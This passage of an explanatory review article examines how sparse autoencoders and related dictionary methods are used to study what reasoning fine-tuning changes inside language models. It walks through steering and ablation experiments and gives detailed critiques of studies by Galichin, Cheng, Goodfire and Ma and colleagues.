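# Sparse feature analysis of how reasoning fine-tuning changes a model's internal mechanisms

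## Reasoning fine-tuning and sparse feature dictionaries

Reasoning fine-tuning trains a language model that answers briefly to write a long chain of thought, often thousands of words, before it answers. The model is called the base model before this training and the reasoning model after it. The two have the same architecture and differ only in their weights. Sparse feature analysis is one way to study how that difference affects what happens inside the network. Researchers record each model's internal activations, break them into many components called features, and compare the features of the two models.

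Benchmark scores alone cannot show whether fine-tuning gave a model a new operation or made it run an old one more often, because both changes can raise scores by the same number of points.

### Two training routes

The first route is reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. A well-documented case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained from its base model DeepSeek-V3-Base without any worked examples. As DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes the procedure, the model writes sixteen attempts at each question. A program rewards an attempt for a correct final answer, and separately for placing the reasoning between designated tags. The attempt then receives an advantage, which compares its reward r with the rewards of the whole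 group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose that four of the sixteen attempts are correct. Ignoring the format reward, each correct attempt has a reward of 1 and an advantage of about +1.7, while each of the other twelve has a reward of 0 and an advantage of about −0.6. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts and lowers the probability of those in the incorrect ones. The reward does not depend on the reasoning steps.

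The second route is distillation, here meaning supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces written by a stronger model. The student model learns to predict each next token of the trace. DeepSeek's teacher model was DeepSeek-R1, a successor to R1-Zero trained in alternating supervised and RL stages. The training set had about 800,000 samples, of which about 600,000 were reasoning traces. For these, DeepSeek sampled several responses per prompt and kept only the correct ones. The other samples covered writing, factual questions and other general tasks. The average mathematics sample was about 6,100 tokens long. DeepSeek fine-tuned several open models on this data for two or three epochs, without an RL stage.

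RL trains a model on its own attempts, so a habit can become more common only if the model already produces it occasionally. A distilled model learns from another model's text, including its verbal habits, and may write "wait" because the teacher did. Distillation also worked better than RL for smaller models. Starting from Qwen2.5-32B, DeepSeek reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, with RL alone and 72.6% with distillation.

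Studies often compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen team, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, or Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Both reasoning models are distilled, so results about them mainly describe the effects of imitating DeepSeek-R1 and may not carry over to RL. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared nine pairs and concluded that distillation and RL change different things.

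### What changes in the output

On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Venhoff and colleagues measured accuracy of 32.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and 94.0% for its distilled version. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems, the figures were 45.6% and 94.3%. DeepSeek's own MATH500 score for the distilled model is 89.1%, so the size of the gain depends on sampling and grading. More importantly, Llama-3.1-8B is a raw text predictor with no instruction tuning, and the distillation data included general question answering. Some of the gain probably comes from learning to answer questions in the expected form, and some of the internal change will come from that too.

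The answers also become much longer. On 366 problems from contests held in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 8,793 thinking tokens and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model from OpenAI, averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. GPT-4o is not the base of DeepSeek-R1, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of training. The smaller distilled models write answers of similar length. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) found that responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B run from about 4,000 tokens on MATH500 to about 13,000 on AIME 2025.

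Extra tokens alone help little. GPT-4o's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose only from 9.3% to 13.4% with a majority vote over 64 independent attempts at each problem. Independent attempts cannot build on or correct one another, as later tokens in a chain of thought can do with earlier ones.

Hesitation tokens are words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the count of ten reflective words rose five- to seven-fold over R1-Zero's training. The word "wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek presents this as an "aha moment". But the company also doubled the maximum response length at about step 8,200, and performance and response length both jumped at that point, so the reward alone may not explain the late spikes.

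Many studies rely on hesitation tokens such as "wait", partly because they are easy to count. But a model can write "wait" and then confirm what it had, without backtracking, which means abandoning a line of reasoning and trying another. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), cites evidence that reflection during a response is mostly confirmatory and rarely changes the final answer. A feature that controls the word "wait" might therefore have little to do with finding errors.

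### From activations to features

A language model of this kind handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token it holds a vector, the residual stream, that each layer reads from and adds to. In Qwen2.5-1.5B the vector has 1,536 entries. If h is the vector that enters a layer, and one leaves out normalisation steps, the layer makes two additions:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

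h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention brings in information from earlier token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. After the last layer, the 28th in the Qwen pair, the model turns the vector into probabilities for the next token.

Many single neurons (the hidden units in an MLP) are poor units of study because they respond to several unrelated things, such as closing brackets, French text and the word "however", which makes them hard to label. Such neurons are called polysemantic. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so it stores them as overlapping directions spread across many neurons. Only a few concepts are present at any one token, so the overlap does limited harm, and a method that looks for a small number of active directions has some chance of recovering the concepts.

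A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is such a method. It is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, while the language model itself stays fixed. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, give the standard form. An encoder maps the activation x to a list of feature activations z, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

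z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of D is the decoder direction of one feature, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The list z is far longer than x; for example, Cheng and colleagues used 65,536 features for one layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A dictionary of that size could copy its input perfectly using meaningless directions, so training must keep most features at zero.

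One way is to put a price on activation. The loss becomes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, the second (the L1 penalty) is the sum of the feature activations, and λ sets the price. The penalty has a side effect. Suppose that x lies exactly along one decoder direction of length 1, with a true strength of 3. Lowering the activation by a small amount e costs e² in reconstruction and saves λe in penalty, so the loss is smallest at e = λ/2. With λ = 0.1 the feature settles at 2.95. This bias towards weak activations is called shrinkage.

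With this formula, the network could also halve the penalty without changing its reconstruction, by halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction. Hu, Ward and colleagues prevent this by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction.

The other way to enforce sparsity is TopK, where the encoder computes all its outputs, keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero. The loss is the reconstruction error alone, so there is no penalty to shrink the feature activations. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of features, however simple or complex the model's activation is at that token.

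In a toy example, the residual stream has four dimensions, the dictionary has six features, and the offset c is zero. At one token, the activation is x = (3.1, 1.2, 2.0, 0.8), and the encoder outputs 3.0, 2.0, 1.0, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.5. TopK with K = 3 keeps the first three, which are the largest.

| Feature | Label | Activation | Decoder direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hesitation | 3 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0, 0) |
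| 2 | algebra | 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1.2, 1.6, 0) |
| 3 | end of sentence | 1 | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| Sum | | | | (3, 1.2, 2.2, 0.8) |

The reconstruction misses x by (0.1, 0, −0.2, 0), a squared error of 0.05. Three features are active, and the dictionary's L0 is the average of this count over many tokens. L0 is typically between 20 and 200 for real dictionaries that reconstruct full activations. Some error always remains, and an analysis of the features alone misses whatever that error contains.

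The features also vary between training runs. Venhoff and colleagues cite a finding by Paulo and Belrose that large SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds share only about 30% of their features. The figure was 93.3% for Venhoff and colleagues' own SAE, which has just 15 features. Because the large dictionaries that most researchers use overlap so little, a feature's absence from one of them is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

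A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder structure as an SAE, but it learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so the error term becomes ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖². An SAE feature describes something present in the activations at one point, while a transcoder feature describes a step of computation, since its encoder may detect one pattern (say, the end of a calculation) and its decoder write another (the direction that leads to "wait"). To compare two models, a crosscoder learns one dictionary from the activations of both at once, and a transcoder adapter learns only the difference between their MLPs.

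### Labels and interventions

Training gives a feature a number and a direction. Researchers label it afterwards, commonly using two sources. One is the passages in which the feature is most active, which Hu, Ward and colleagues found by searching about 37 million tokens of reasoning text. The other is the tokens that the feature promotes, which researchers find by passing the decoder direction through the matrix that turns the final residual stream into next-token scores. This second method ignores the effects of later layers, so it is most reliable for features near the end of the network.

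There are hundreds of thousands of features, too many for people to read, so language models do much of the labelling. Hu, Ward and colleagues used a two-step procedure. In the first step, a model wrote a description of 10 to 15 words based on up to ten of the feature's strongest passages. In the second, a model received that description and ten new passages, five that activate the feature and five drawn at random, and had to sort them into the two groups. Guessing would score 0.50. Their transcoder-adapter features scored 0.82 to 0.84 on strongly activating passages, against 0.80 for ordinary MLP neurons, a smaller advantage than the usual complaints about polysemanticity might suggest. When the activating passages were a uniform sample, the score dropped to between 0.69 and 0.73, so the labels describe a feature's strong activations better than its typical ones.

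The test is also lenient. Random passages seldom resemble the one described, so a label such as "expresses doubt" could pass even if the feature responds only to the word "wait". Activating text also cannot show whether training created a feature, because it shows only which inputs trigger the feature in the model under study, and the base model may represent the same thing.

Researchers test what a feature does by changing the model's activations. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model generates text. In the toy case, adding twice the hesitation direction changes x to (5.1, 1.2, 2.0, 0.8). If the model now writes "wait" where it otherwise would not, adding the direction is enough to produce the word in that context. Ablation removes a feature's contribution, which here leaves (0.1, 1.2, 2.0, 0.8), and tests whether the behaviour fails without it. Ablation can also be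 partial. Cheng and colleagues multiply an activation by 1 − α and try α at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1, where 1 is full ablation.

Neither test is conclusive. Steering a model strongly enough in almost any direction will disturb it, and the disturbed text may contain more repetition or hesitation. A random vector of the same length is a useful control, and Venhoff and colleagues included one in their experiments. Ablation can make an important feature look unimportant, because a second feature with a similar role may hide the loss of the first.

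### Three candidate answers

One possibility is that reasoning fine-tuning adds new features. If so, some directions in the reasoning model would carry no comparable information in the base model, and steering the base model along them should not produce the behaviour.

Fine-tuning might instead reuse existing features in new ways. The base model would already have the direction, but with a different effect. Perhaps the direction represents doubt in the text in both models, and only the reasoning model's later layers use it to produce "wait". The two models' dictionaries would then be very similar, even though the same steering vector has different results in each. The survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues cites related work by Ward and others, which found directions for backtracking already present in base models.

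Alternatively, the training may change how often and when existing features act. On this view, the base model already has both the direction and its effect but fails to use them at the right moments. If so, steering the base model at well-chosen tokens should give it much of the reasoning model's performance without changing any weights. Venhoff and colleagues state this view in their paper's title, though they confine it largely to RL.

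An older dispute about model outputs is relevant to this choice but doesn't settle it. The survey describes results by Yue and colleagues in which an RL-trained model beats its base on a single attempt, but the base catches up when both get many attempts per problem. This suggests that RL brings out abilities the base already had. Liu and colleagues, however, found solutions after RL that were absent from the base model. The proposed reconciliation is that RL expands what a model can do only if earlier supervised training has taught it the basic skills. Even if Yue and colleagues are right, their result is consistent with reuse, better timing, or new features, since new features could make an occasional success reliable.

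"New" means new relative to a particular base model. A recent base model's pre-training data may include reasoning traces. To rule this out, DeepSeek ran one RL experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, before the first reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version of the same model, so some improvement is possible without exposure to such traces. Such exposure could still explain why a later base model already has a direction for backtracking.

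All three answers can also be true of one model, each for different features. The third is the easiest to confuse with an artefact. A reasoning model's output often contains "wait", and a feature that responds to that word will be more active on that output in any model, whether or not the model was trained for reasoning. A fair comparison of firing rates therefore requires both models to read the same text.

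## Observing which features fire during a chain of thought

The simplest kind of study trains one sparse dictionary on one reasoning model and looks at which features are active while the model works on a problem. It needs no base model and no second dictionary. The hard part is choosing a few features from tens of thousands and checking that they are related to reasoning.

### Choosing features by their words

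In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025) chose features by vocabulary. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on the output of layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, about 60% of the way through the network. The training text was half chatbot conversations and half reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1.

Galichin and colleagues built a word list by comparing R1's traces with reference solutions to the same mathematics problems and looking for words that appeared far more often in the traces. They removed words that are common in books and picked ten of the remaining candidates by hand, including "alternatively" and the phrase "let me". They made an exception for "but", which was too common to pass the filter, and counted it only when capitalized because a lower-case "but" mostly appears outside reasoning.

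They also tested whether the ten words matter by preventing the model from writing any of them. Accuracy fell on AIME 2024, MATH500 and GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions), and the answers became shorter. Banning ten random words instead made no significant difference, averaged over ten such lists. The drop in accuracy is plausible, since a model that cannot write "But" or "Wait" may be unable to start a sentence correcting itself. But the test only concerns words in the output, so it gives no evidence about any particular feature.

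The ranking uses a number called ReasonScore. Let A be a feature's average activation near the ten words, as a share of the total for all features there, and let B be the same share over the rest of the text. "Near" means from two tokens before a word to three tokens after it. Then

ReasonScore = A · H^0.7 − B

The factor H is a normalised entropy. It measures how evenly the feature's activation spreads over the ten words. If p_r is the fraction that falls near word r,

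H = −(1 / log 10) Σ p_r log p_r

H is 1 for a perfectly even spread and 0 for a feature that fires near only one word. With A at 0.4% and B at 0.1%, a feature that fires equally near all ten words scores 0.3%. If it fires equally near only two of them, H is about 0.30, H^0.7 is about 0.43, and the score drops to about 0.07%. If it fires near only one word, the score is −0.1%.

The entropy factor therefore removes features that detect a single word, but not features that respond to the whole group, such as one that fires at any hedging or contrasting word. Galichin and colleagues added the window around each word to capture activity just before and after the model changes direction, but it also gives credit to a feature that fires on the comma after "Wait".

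In the AAAI version of their paper, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) computed the score over 10 million tokens of reasoning traces and selected the top 0.3%, or 200 features. The scores decline smoothly past that point, so the cutoff mostly reflects how many features people could inspect. They examined the passages that activated each feature and the tokens it promoted, and kept 46 features that they could describe as uncertainty, exploration or reflection. All the passages came from reasoning traces, so this inspection could not rule out features that are just as active on other text, such as recipes or legal documents.

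They also labelled the 46 features by a second method. They amplified or weakened each feature and asked GPT-4o to describe the feature's effect from the resulting texts. The two sets of labels often differ. Feature 61104, labelled as uncertainty in the manual analysis, falls under "semantic elaboration and conceptual depth" in GPT-4o's grouping. Feature 25953 changes from exploration to self-correction and backtracking, and feature 46691 from reflection to the handling of edge cases. The manual labels mostly describe what a feature responds to, while GPT-4o's describe what it causes, so the two sets do not necessarily contradict each other. But the label "uncertainty" cannot be used to explain the effect of amplifying feature 61104.

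Fang and colleagues (January 2026) select features by their effect on output tokens. This criterion favours features that can influence the text, whether or not they have any role in finding errors.

### Amplifying the chosen features

Galichin and colleagues then steered the model with individual features. If x is the activation at layer 19, d the feature's decoder direction and m the largest activation they had observed for that feature, the steered activation is

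x′ = x + 2md

The model receives twice the feature's observed maximum while it writes its response. The researchers chose the factor of 2 after trying values from 1 to 8 with ten features on MATH500.

They first screened all 46 features on MATH500. Nine raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 had little effect or lowered it by up to 2 points, and eight lowered it by up to 4 points. So amplifying a "reasoning feature" usually did not improve reasoning. They kept the nine best and added feature 3942, which shortened answers with little loss of accuracy. They tested these ten on all three benchmarks, taking a majority vote over four responses to each question. The AAAI version gives results for seven of them. Without steering, the model scored 53.3% on AIME 2024, 93.2% on MATH500 and 50.0% on GPQA Diamond. The table shows how each feature changed these scores, in percentage points,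 and the average length of the chain of thought.

| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 score | AIME 2024 length | MATH500 score | MATH500 length | GPQA Diamond score | GPQA Diamond length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3942 | +3.4 | −10% | −0.2 | −13% | −3.5 | −15% |
| 4395 | +3.4 | +19% | +2.2 | +5% | +2.0 | +8% |
| 16441 | +6.7 | +13% | +1.8 | +5% | +4.0 | +5% |
| 16778 | +3.4 | +14% | +0.8 | +21% | +1.0 | +14% |
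| 25953 | +6.7 | +3% | +1.0 | +8% | +3.0 | +3% |
| 46691 | +3.4 | +13% | +1.0 | +8% | +4.0 | +1% |
| 61104 | +13.4 | −3% | +1.8 | −8% | +3.0 | −5% |

The largest gain is 13.4 points, from feature 61104 on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, so this is the difference between 16 and 20 correct answers. If the problems are treated as independent draws, a score near 53% has a standard error of about 9 points. MATH500 has far more problems, but Galichin and colleagues picked nine of the features because they had done well on it, and some of that success was probably luck. Retesting the features on the same problems does not fully remove this bias. GPQA Diamond is the fairest test of the three, since it played no part in the selection and has 198 questions. The best gain there is 4 points, or eight questions.

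Galichin and colleagues conclude that amplifying certain features lengthens the chain of thought and goes along with better performance. Five of the seven features in the table fit this description on all three benchmarks. Feature 61104 is an exception, since amplifying it shortened the answers on every benchmark but produced the largest gain on AIME 2024. The abstract also pairs a gain of 2.2 points with traces that are 20.5% longer, but these numbers come from different features. Amplifying feature 4395 raised the MATH500 score by 2.2 points with about 5% more tokens, while amplifying feature 16778 raised it by 0.8 points with 20.5% more. Longer answers are therefore a poor explanation for the gains.

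Comparing versions of the paper gives some idea of how stable the results are. In the first version, from March 2025, Galichin and colleagues reported single attempts instead of majority votes and tested four other features. All four lengthened the answers on every benchmark, but only one improved accuracy on all three. Another feature, 15136, raised the AIME 2024 score from 46.6% to 60.0% but lowered the scores on MATH500 and GPQA Diamond. The unsteered model's GPQA Diamond score was 54.0% in the first version and 50.0% in the AAAI version, even though the AAAI version used majority voting, which usually raises scores. The best steered score in the AAAI version is also 54.0%, so the 4-point gain from steering is the same size as the difference between the unsteered model's two scores.

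The SAE's reported quality also differs between versions. The revised preprint by Galichin and colleagues states that the SAE explains 68.5% of the variance in the model's activations, with an average of 86 active features. The AAAI version gives 84.2% and 85 features, although it describes the same training settings. The unexplained variance is therefore about twice as large in the preprint (31.5%) as in the AAAI version (15.8%). Steering adds a direction to the original activation, so the unexplained variance does not directly affect the benchmark results. It matters more for the claim that the 46 features cover the model's reasoning behaviour.

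A more serious problem is that Galichin and colleagues report no steering with random features or with random vectors of the same length, although they used random words as a control in the word-ban test. Steering in many other directions might therefore produce similar gains, for instance by happening to make the model less likely to stop early.

The effect of steering also depends on when it begins. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) describes two SAEs for the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, one for general reasoning and one for mathematics. Goodfire, which builds interpretability tools, normally steers a model from the first token of its response, but this failed with R1. Steering had the intended effect only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…"

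More than 95% of R1's English traces begin with "Okay,". Goodfire suggests that such openings were so common in training that the model treats them as part of the prompt. Some evidence comes from attention sinks, tokens with far higher average activation than normal. They usually occur at the start of a response, but in R1 they occurred near the end of the opening phrase. A steering experiment may therefore fail only because the researcher started steering too early.

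The choice of steering strength can also make a test misleading. In most models, amplifying a feature more and more makes the output fixate on the feature's subject and then become incoherent. When Goodfire amplified some features in R1, the model returned to its original behaviour before becoming incoherent. The researchers hypothesise that the model detects its own confusion and corrects course, as it does when it backtracks. They present this as an early observation that they had not studied systematically, and they report no matched test on DeepSeek-V3-Base. If the effect is real, a test at a single strength, such as the factor of 2 that Galichin and colleagues used for every feature, could miss a feature that works at a lower strength.

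### One model with and without its chain of thought

Cheng and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in Thinking mode, where it writes its chain of thought as usual, and NoThinking mode, where they force the thinking section to stay empty so that the model goes straight to its solution. They trained a separate SAE for each mode on the residual stream at layer 13, using answers to problems from a large mathematics collection. They studied the 20 features with the highest total activation in each mode, at three levels of difficulty: 40 problems from a high-school competition (easy), 60 AIME problems (medium) and 503 olympiad problems (hard).

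In Thinking mode, the most active feature, number 4416, had an activation of 75.2 on easy problems, 72.8 on medium ones and 73.9 on hard ones. The next most active, feature 8893, had an activation of about 53. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a reasoning pathway that stays the same regardless of difficulty. They call feature 4416 a "reasoning monitor", based on passages such as intermediate calculations, "let's see" and "isn't working".

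The numbers for the three difficulty levels are comparable in that a single SAE produced them all, but their interpretation is less certain. Cheng and colleagues report that the top 20 features have a mean activation of about 9, a maximum of about 75 and a standard deviation of about 19. These statistics are consistent with features 4416 and 8893 averaging 75 and 53 and the other 18 averaging about 3. If the averages run over all tokens, feature 4416 must be strongly active almost everywhere. Ranking by total activation favours such features. A feature that is always on would have the same value at every difficulty level, even if it were unrelated to monitoring. The example passages do not rule this out, since they include ordinary arithmetic as well as doubt.

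The claimed contrast with NoThinking mode is also weaker than it appears. The leading feature there, 10770, moved only from 60.5 on easy problems to 59.5 on hard ones, which is at least as steady. Cheng and colleagues base their claim that NoThinking mode adapts to difficulty on the 100 most strongly activating tokens. Feature 10770 accounts for 37% of these on easy problems, 83% on medium ones and 100% on hard ones, while feature 4416 goes from 82% to 96% to 100%. But the hard set has more than twelve times as many problems as the easy set. The top 100 tokens from a larger set are more extreme, so the feature with the highest peaks tends to account for all of them. The difference in set size alone could therefore produce the trend in both modes.

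Activation sizes from the two SAEs cannot be compared directly. Doubling a TopK SAE's encoder outputs and halving the length of its decoder directions would double every activation without changing which features it selects or what it reconstructs. Peaks of 75 in one dictionary and 60 in the other are comparable only if both have decoder directions of the same length, and Cheng and colleagues describe no such normalisation. The training also differed, with the Thinking SAE making four passes over 108 million tokens in batches of 1,024 and the NoThinking SAE making three passes over 65 million tokens in batches of 128. If batch sizes are counted in tokens, the NoThinking SAE received about 3.6 times as many updates. Two dictionaries can also divide the same information differently, with one strong feature in the first and several weaker ones in the second. The contrast between "sparse and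 intense" and "diffuse" activations might therefore come mostly from the dictionaries rather than the model.

A single SAE trained on a mixture of both kinds of text would remove most of these problems. The texts themselves would still differ, because a chain of thought contains more prose and less notation than a bare solution. This difference probably explains much of what Cheng and colleagues found when they sorted the activating tokens into categories. On easy problems, words such as "therefore" and "step" made up 6.1% of the activating tokens in Thinking mode and 2.9% in NoThinking mode. On medium problems, the shares were almost equal, at 5.5% and 5.3%.

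### Suppressing the most active features

Cheng and colleagues also reduced the activation of three features, one at a time, while the model was writing its chain of thought. They picked the three with the highest total activation on the easy problems. They do not state which of the four suppression strengths they used for the reported results.

| Change after suppression | Feature 28634 | Feature 4416 | Feature 8893 |
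|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitation and self-talk markers per 1,000 tokens | +34.17 | −19.38 | −4.33 |
| Mathematical typesetting per 1,000 tokens | −40.28 | −35.22 | −29.54 |
| Final answers in the required box | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Length of output | +454% | +410% | +107% |
| Distinct words per token | −63% | −37% | −42% |

They conclude that reasoning and mathematical formatting share the same features, since suppressing any of the three features damages both. They also conclude that the model compensates for a disruption by writing more, and that the features regulate self-monitoring in opposite directions, because hesitation rises when feature 28634 is suppressed and falls when feature 4416 is suppressed.

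A simpler reading is that the model broke down and began to repeat itself. Text in a loop becomes very long and has few distinct words. It may never reach the end of the thinking section, where the boxed answer would follow, so the absence of boxed answers would not be evidence about shared features. The opposite changes in hesitation could depend on which phrase the model repeats, since a loop containing "wait" raises the count and a loop of arithmetic lowers it. Cheng and colleagues do not report accuracy, which would have helped to distinguish mild damage from collapse.

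They did not suppress random features either. A useful control would need features of similar strength, since most features in a dictionary of 65,536 contribute almost nothing at a given token and could be removed harmlessly. Suppressing feature 4416 removes one of the largest components of the residual stream at layer 13, and almost any change of that size might disrupt the model. The description also leaves open whether the altered activation keeps the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct. If not, the reconstruction error could itself cause some of the damage. The experiment shows that the model cannot easily do without these components, but not that they carry out reasoning.

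### Copying features between prompts

In *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025) gave GSM8K problems to Pythia models, a family of ordinary pre-trained language models, using one prompt that asked for a chain of thought and another that asked for a direct answer. They then used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal activations from one run into another, to move a small set of SAE features from the chain-of-thought run into the direct run. They measured the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.

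The transferred features significantly raised the log-probability of the answer in Pythia-2.8B but had no reliable effect in Pythia-70M. Chen and colleagues call this a scale threshold, but two models that differ in size by a factor of 40 cannot show where a threshold lies or whether the change is sudden. A higher log-probability is also a weaker result than a correct solution, because an answer can become much more likely and still be less likely than a wrong one. The chain-of-thought run may also already contain intermediate results, so the transferred features might encode part of the answer instead of a method for finding it.

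This study did include random features as a baseline, and the comparison showed that useful information was spread well beyond the top-ranked features. This is a problem for methods that rank features and study only the first few. The 46 features of Galichin and colleagues, or the three of Cheng and colleagues, could be real parts of the process and still account for little of it.

### Inherited features and reasoning vocabulary

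These experiments use a dictionary for the reasoning model alone, so they cannot show whether fine-tuning created a feature, gave an existing one a new effect, or made it fire more often.

Galichin and colleagues claim that their features are absent from the base model. They tested this in an additional experiment using stage-wise diffing, which retrains a base model's SAE in steps on the reasoning model and its data. None of the 46 features had a close match in the original SAE. However, large SAE dictionaries differ considerably even between training runs on the same model, so the lack of a match is weaker evidence than it sounds.

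Their other checks do not establish whether reasoning fine-tuning created the features. They found similar features in a second reasoning model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, and took this as a sign that reasoning features arise in different model families. However, both models descend from Llama 3.1 and could have inherited the features from it. They also found close matches at layer 15 of the original model for 39.5% of the 200 selected features, compared with 24.0% for random features. This shows that the features are not limited to one layer, but it is not evidence of where they came from. If anything, the Pythia result suggests that such features can arise without reasoning fine-tuning. The Pythia models had none, yet the larger one still had features whose transfer from a chain-of-thought prompt made correct answers more likely.

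In their survey, Hu, Gu and colleagues cite the work of Galichin and colleagues and of Goodfire as evidence that models encode reasoning behaviours as interpretable, steerable directions. The steering results support this if "behaviour" is taken loosely, to include things like writing longer answers or answering quickly. It is harder to say whether the directions represent reasoning or its vocabulary. ReasonScore selects features by their activity around ten words, readers then see those features in passages full of such words, and steering may change how often the model writes them. A feature for a conversational, hesitant style could therefore pass every step. Telling the two apart requires text that contains the words without the reasoning, which the token-injection tests in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) are designed to provide.

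## Trying to falsify the label "reasoning feature"

A cue is a recurring surface sign of reasoning, such as the word "wait" or the phrase "let's break this down". The reasoning itself is how the content develops, for example by backtracking. The two usually occur together in a chain of thought, but either can occur alone. "Wait here for the bus" contains a cue but involves no change of plan. A change of plan can also be described without any of the usual words, as in "The road was closed, so we turned round and took the ferry".

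In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues constructed texts that separate cues from reasoning. They treat the label "reasoning feature" as a hypothesis and search for inputs that refute it. A genuine reasoning feature must meet three criteria:

- **Reasoning specificity.** The feature is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
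- **Non-spurious correlation.** It stays inactive on non-reasoning text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning traces, such as "therefore".
- **Semantic invariance.** Its activation changes little when someone rewrites the reasoning in a different style and keeps the logic.

A difference in activation between reasoning traces and other text is evidence for the first criterion only.

### Why a sparse dictionary may favour cues

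Ma and colleagues begin with a simplified model of an activation on reasoning text:

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of a stable cue and a is the cue's strength. The vector g represents everything that varies between equivalent pieces of reasoning, such as phrasing and the division into steps. It lies in k − 1 other directions, and its coordinate along each one follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/(k − 1), so b·g has an expected energy (squared length) of b².

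The dictionary's decoder directions in this model are exactly the k true directions, all at right angles, so it would reconstruct h perfectly without a sparsity penalty. The L1 penalty moves every coordinate towards zero by λ/2 and sets any coordinate smaller than that to zero. A strong cue loses little, because all its energy is in one coordinate. The energy of the spread-out part is divided among k − 1 small coordinates, and when k is large most of them are smaller than λ/2, so they become zero.

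The theorem puts a limit on what survives. The expected energy that the code keeps from the spread-out part is at most b²Ψ(u), where

Ψ(u) = √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u

u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

The number u is the threshold λ/2 measured in standard deviations of one coordinate. If λ = 0.5 and b = 1, the threshold is 0.25. With 16 directions, each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.25, so u is 1 and at most about 48% of the spread-out part's energy survives (about 15% by the exact formula in the proof). With 144 directions, the standard deviation is about 0.08, so u is 3 and at most about 0.3% survives (about 0.04% by the exact formula). A cue of strength 1 has as much energy as the whole spread-out part, but it shrinks only to 0.75 and keeps 56% of its energy in both cases.

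A TopK dictionary has a similar bias. It keeps at most K/(k − 1) · (2 ln(2(k − 1)) + 2) of the spread-out energy, or about 17% for K = 10 and 1,000 directions.

The theorem's relevance to reasoning depends on its assumptions. Because g has a mean of zero, anything that all reasoning passages share belongs to v₁ by construction, and v₁ need not represent a word. If a model had one stable direction for "this approach has failed", sparse coding would keep it as readily as a direction for "wait". The theorem therefore shows that sparse codes lose whatever is highly variable. Experiments would have to establish whether reasoning is variable in this way. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the opposite assumption, that each basic reasoning behaviour has its own direction, and treats the decoder directions of an SAE as candidates.

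Real dictionaries also differ from the ideal one. They have many more directions than the activation has dimensions, and training could assign some of these directions to common combinations of the coordinates in g. Most of the experimental results come from Gemma dictionaries, which were trained with a penalty on the number of active features, not on the sum of their activations as in the theorem. Ma and colleagues call their theory's value motivational, which seems right.

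### Inserting words into ordinary text

The experiments cover six models, mainly two instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models from Google, at three layers each, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B at layer 19. Ma and colleagues took reasoning text from two collections. s1K-1.1 has 1,000 difficult mathematics problems with reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini, and General Inquiry has about 6,000 questions on science, logic and everyday decisions, also with written-out reasoning. The comparison text came from the Pile, a large collection of general text that includes web pages, books and academic writing.

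They sampled 1,000 passages from each collection, cut them to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage. They then ranked features by Cohen's d, which is the mean of these values on reasoning text minus the mean on comparison text, divided by the pooled standard deviation. For each combination of model, layer and reasoning collection, they took the 100 highest-ranked features as candidates. The candidates' average d was between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main experiments, so they separated the two kinds of text.

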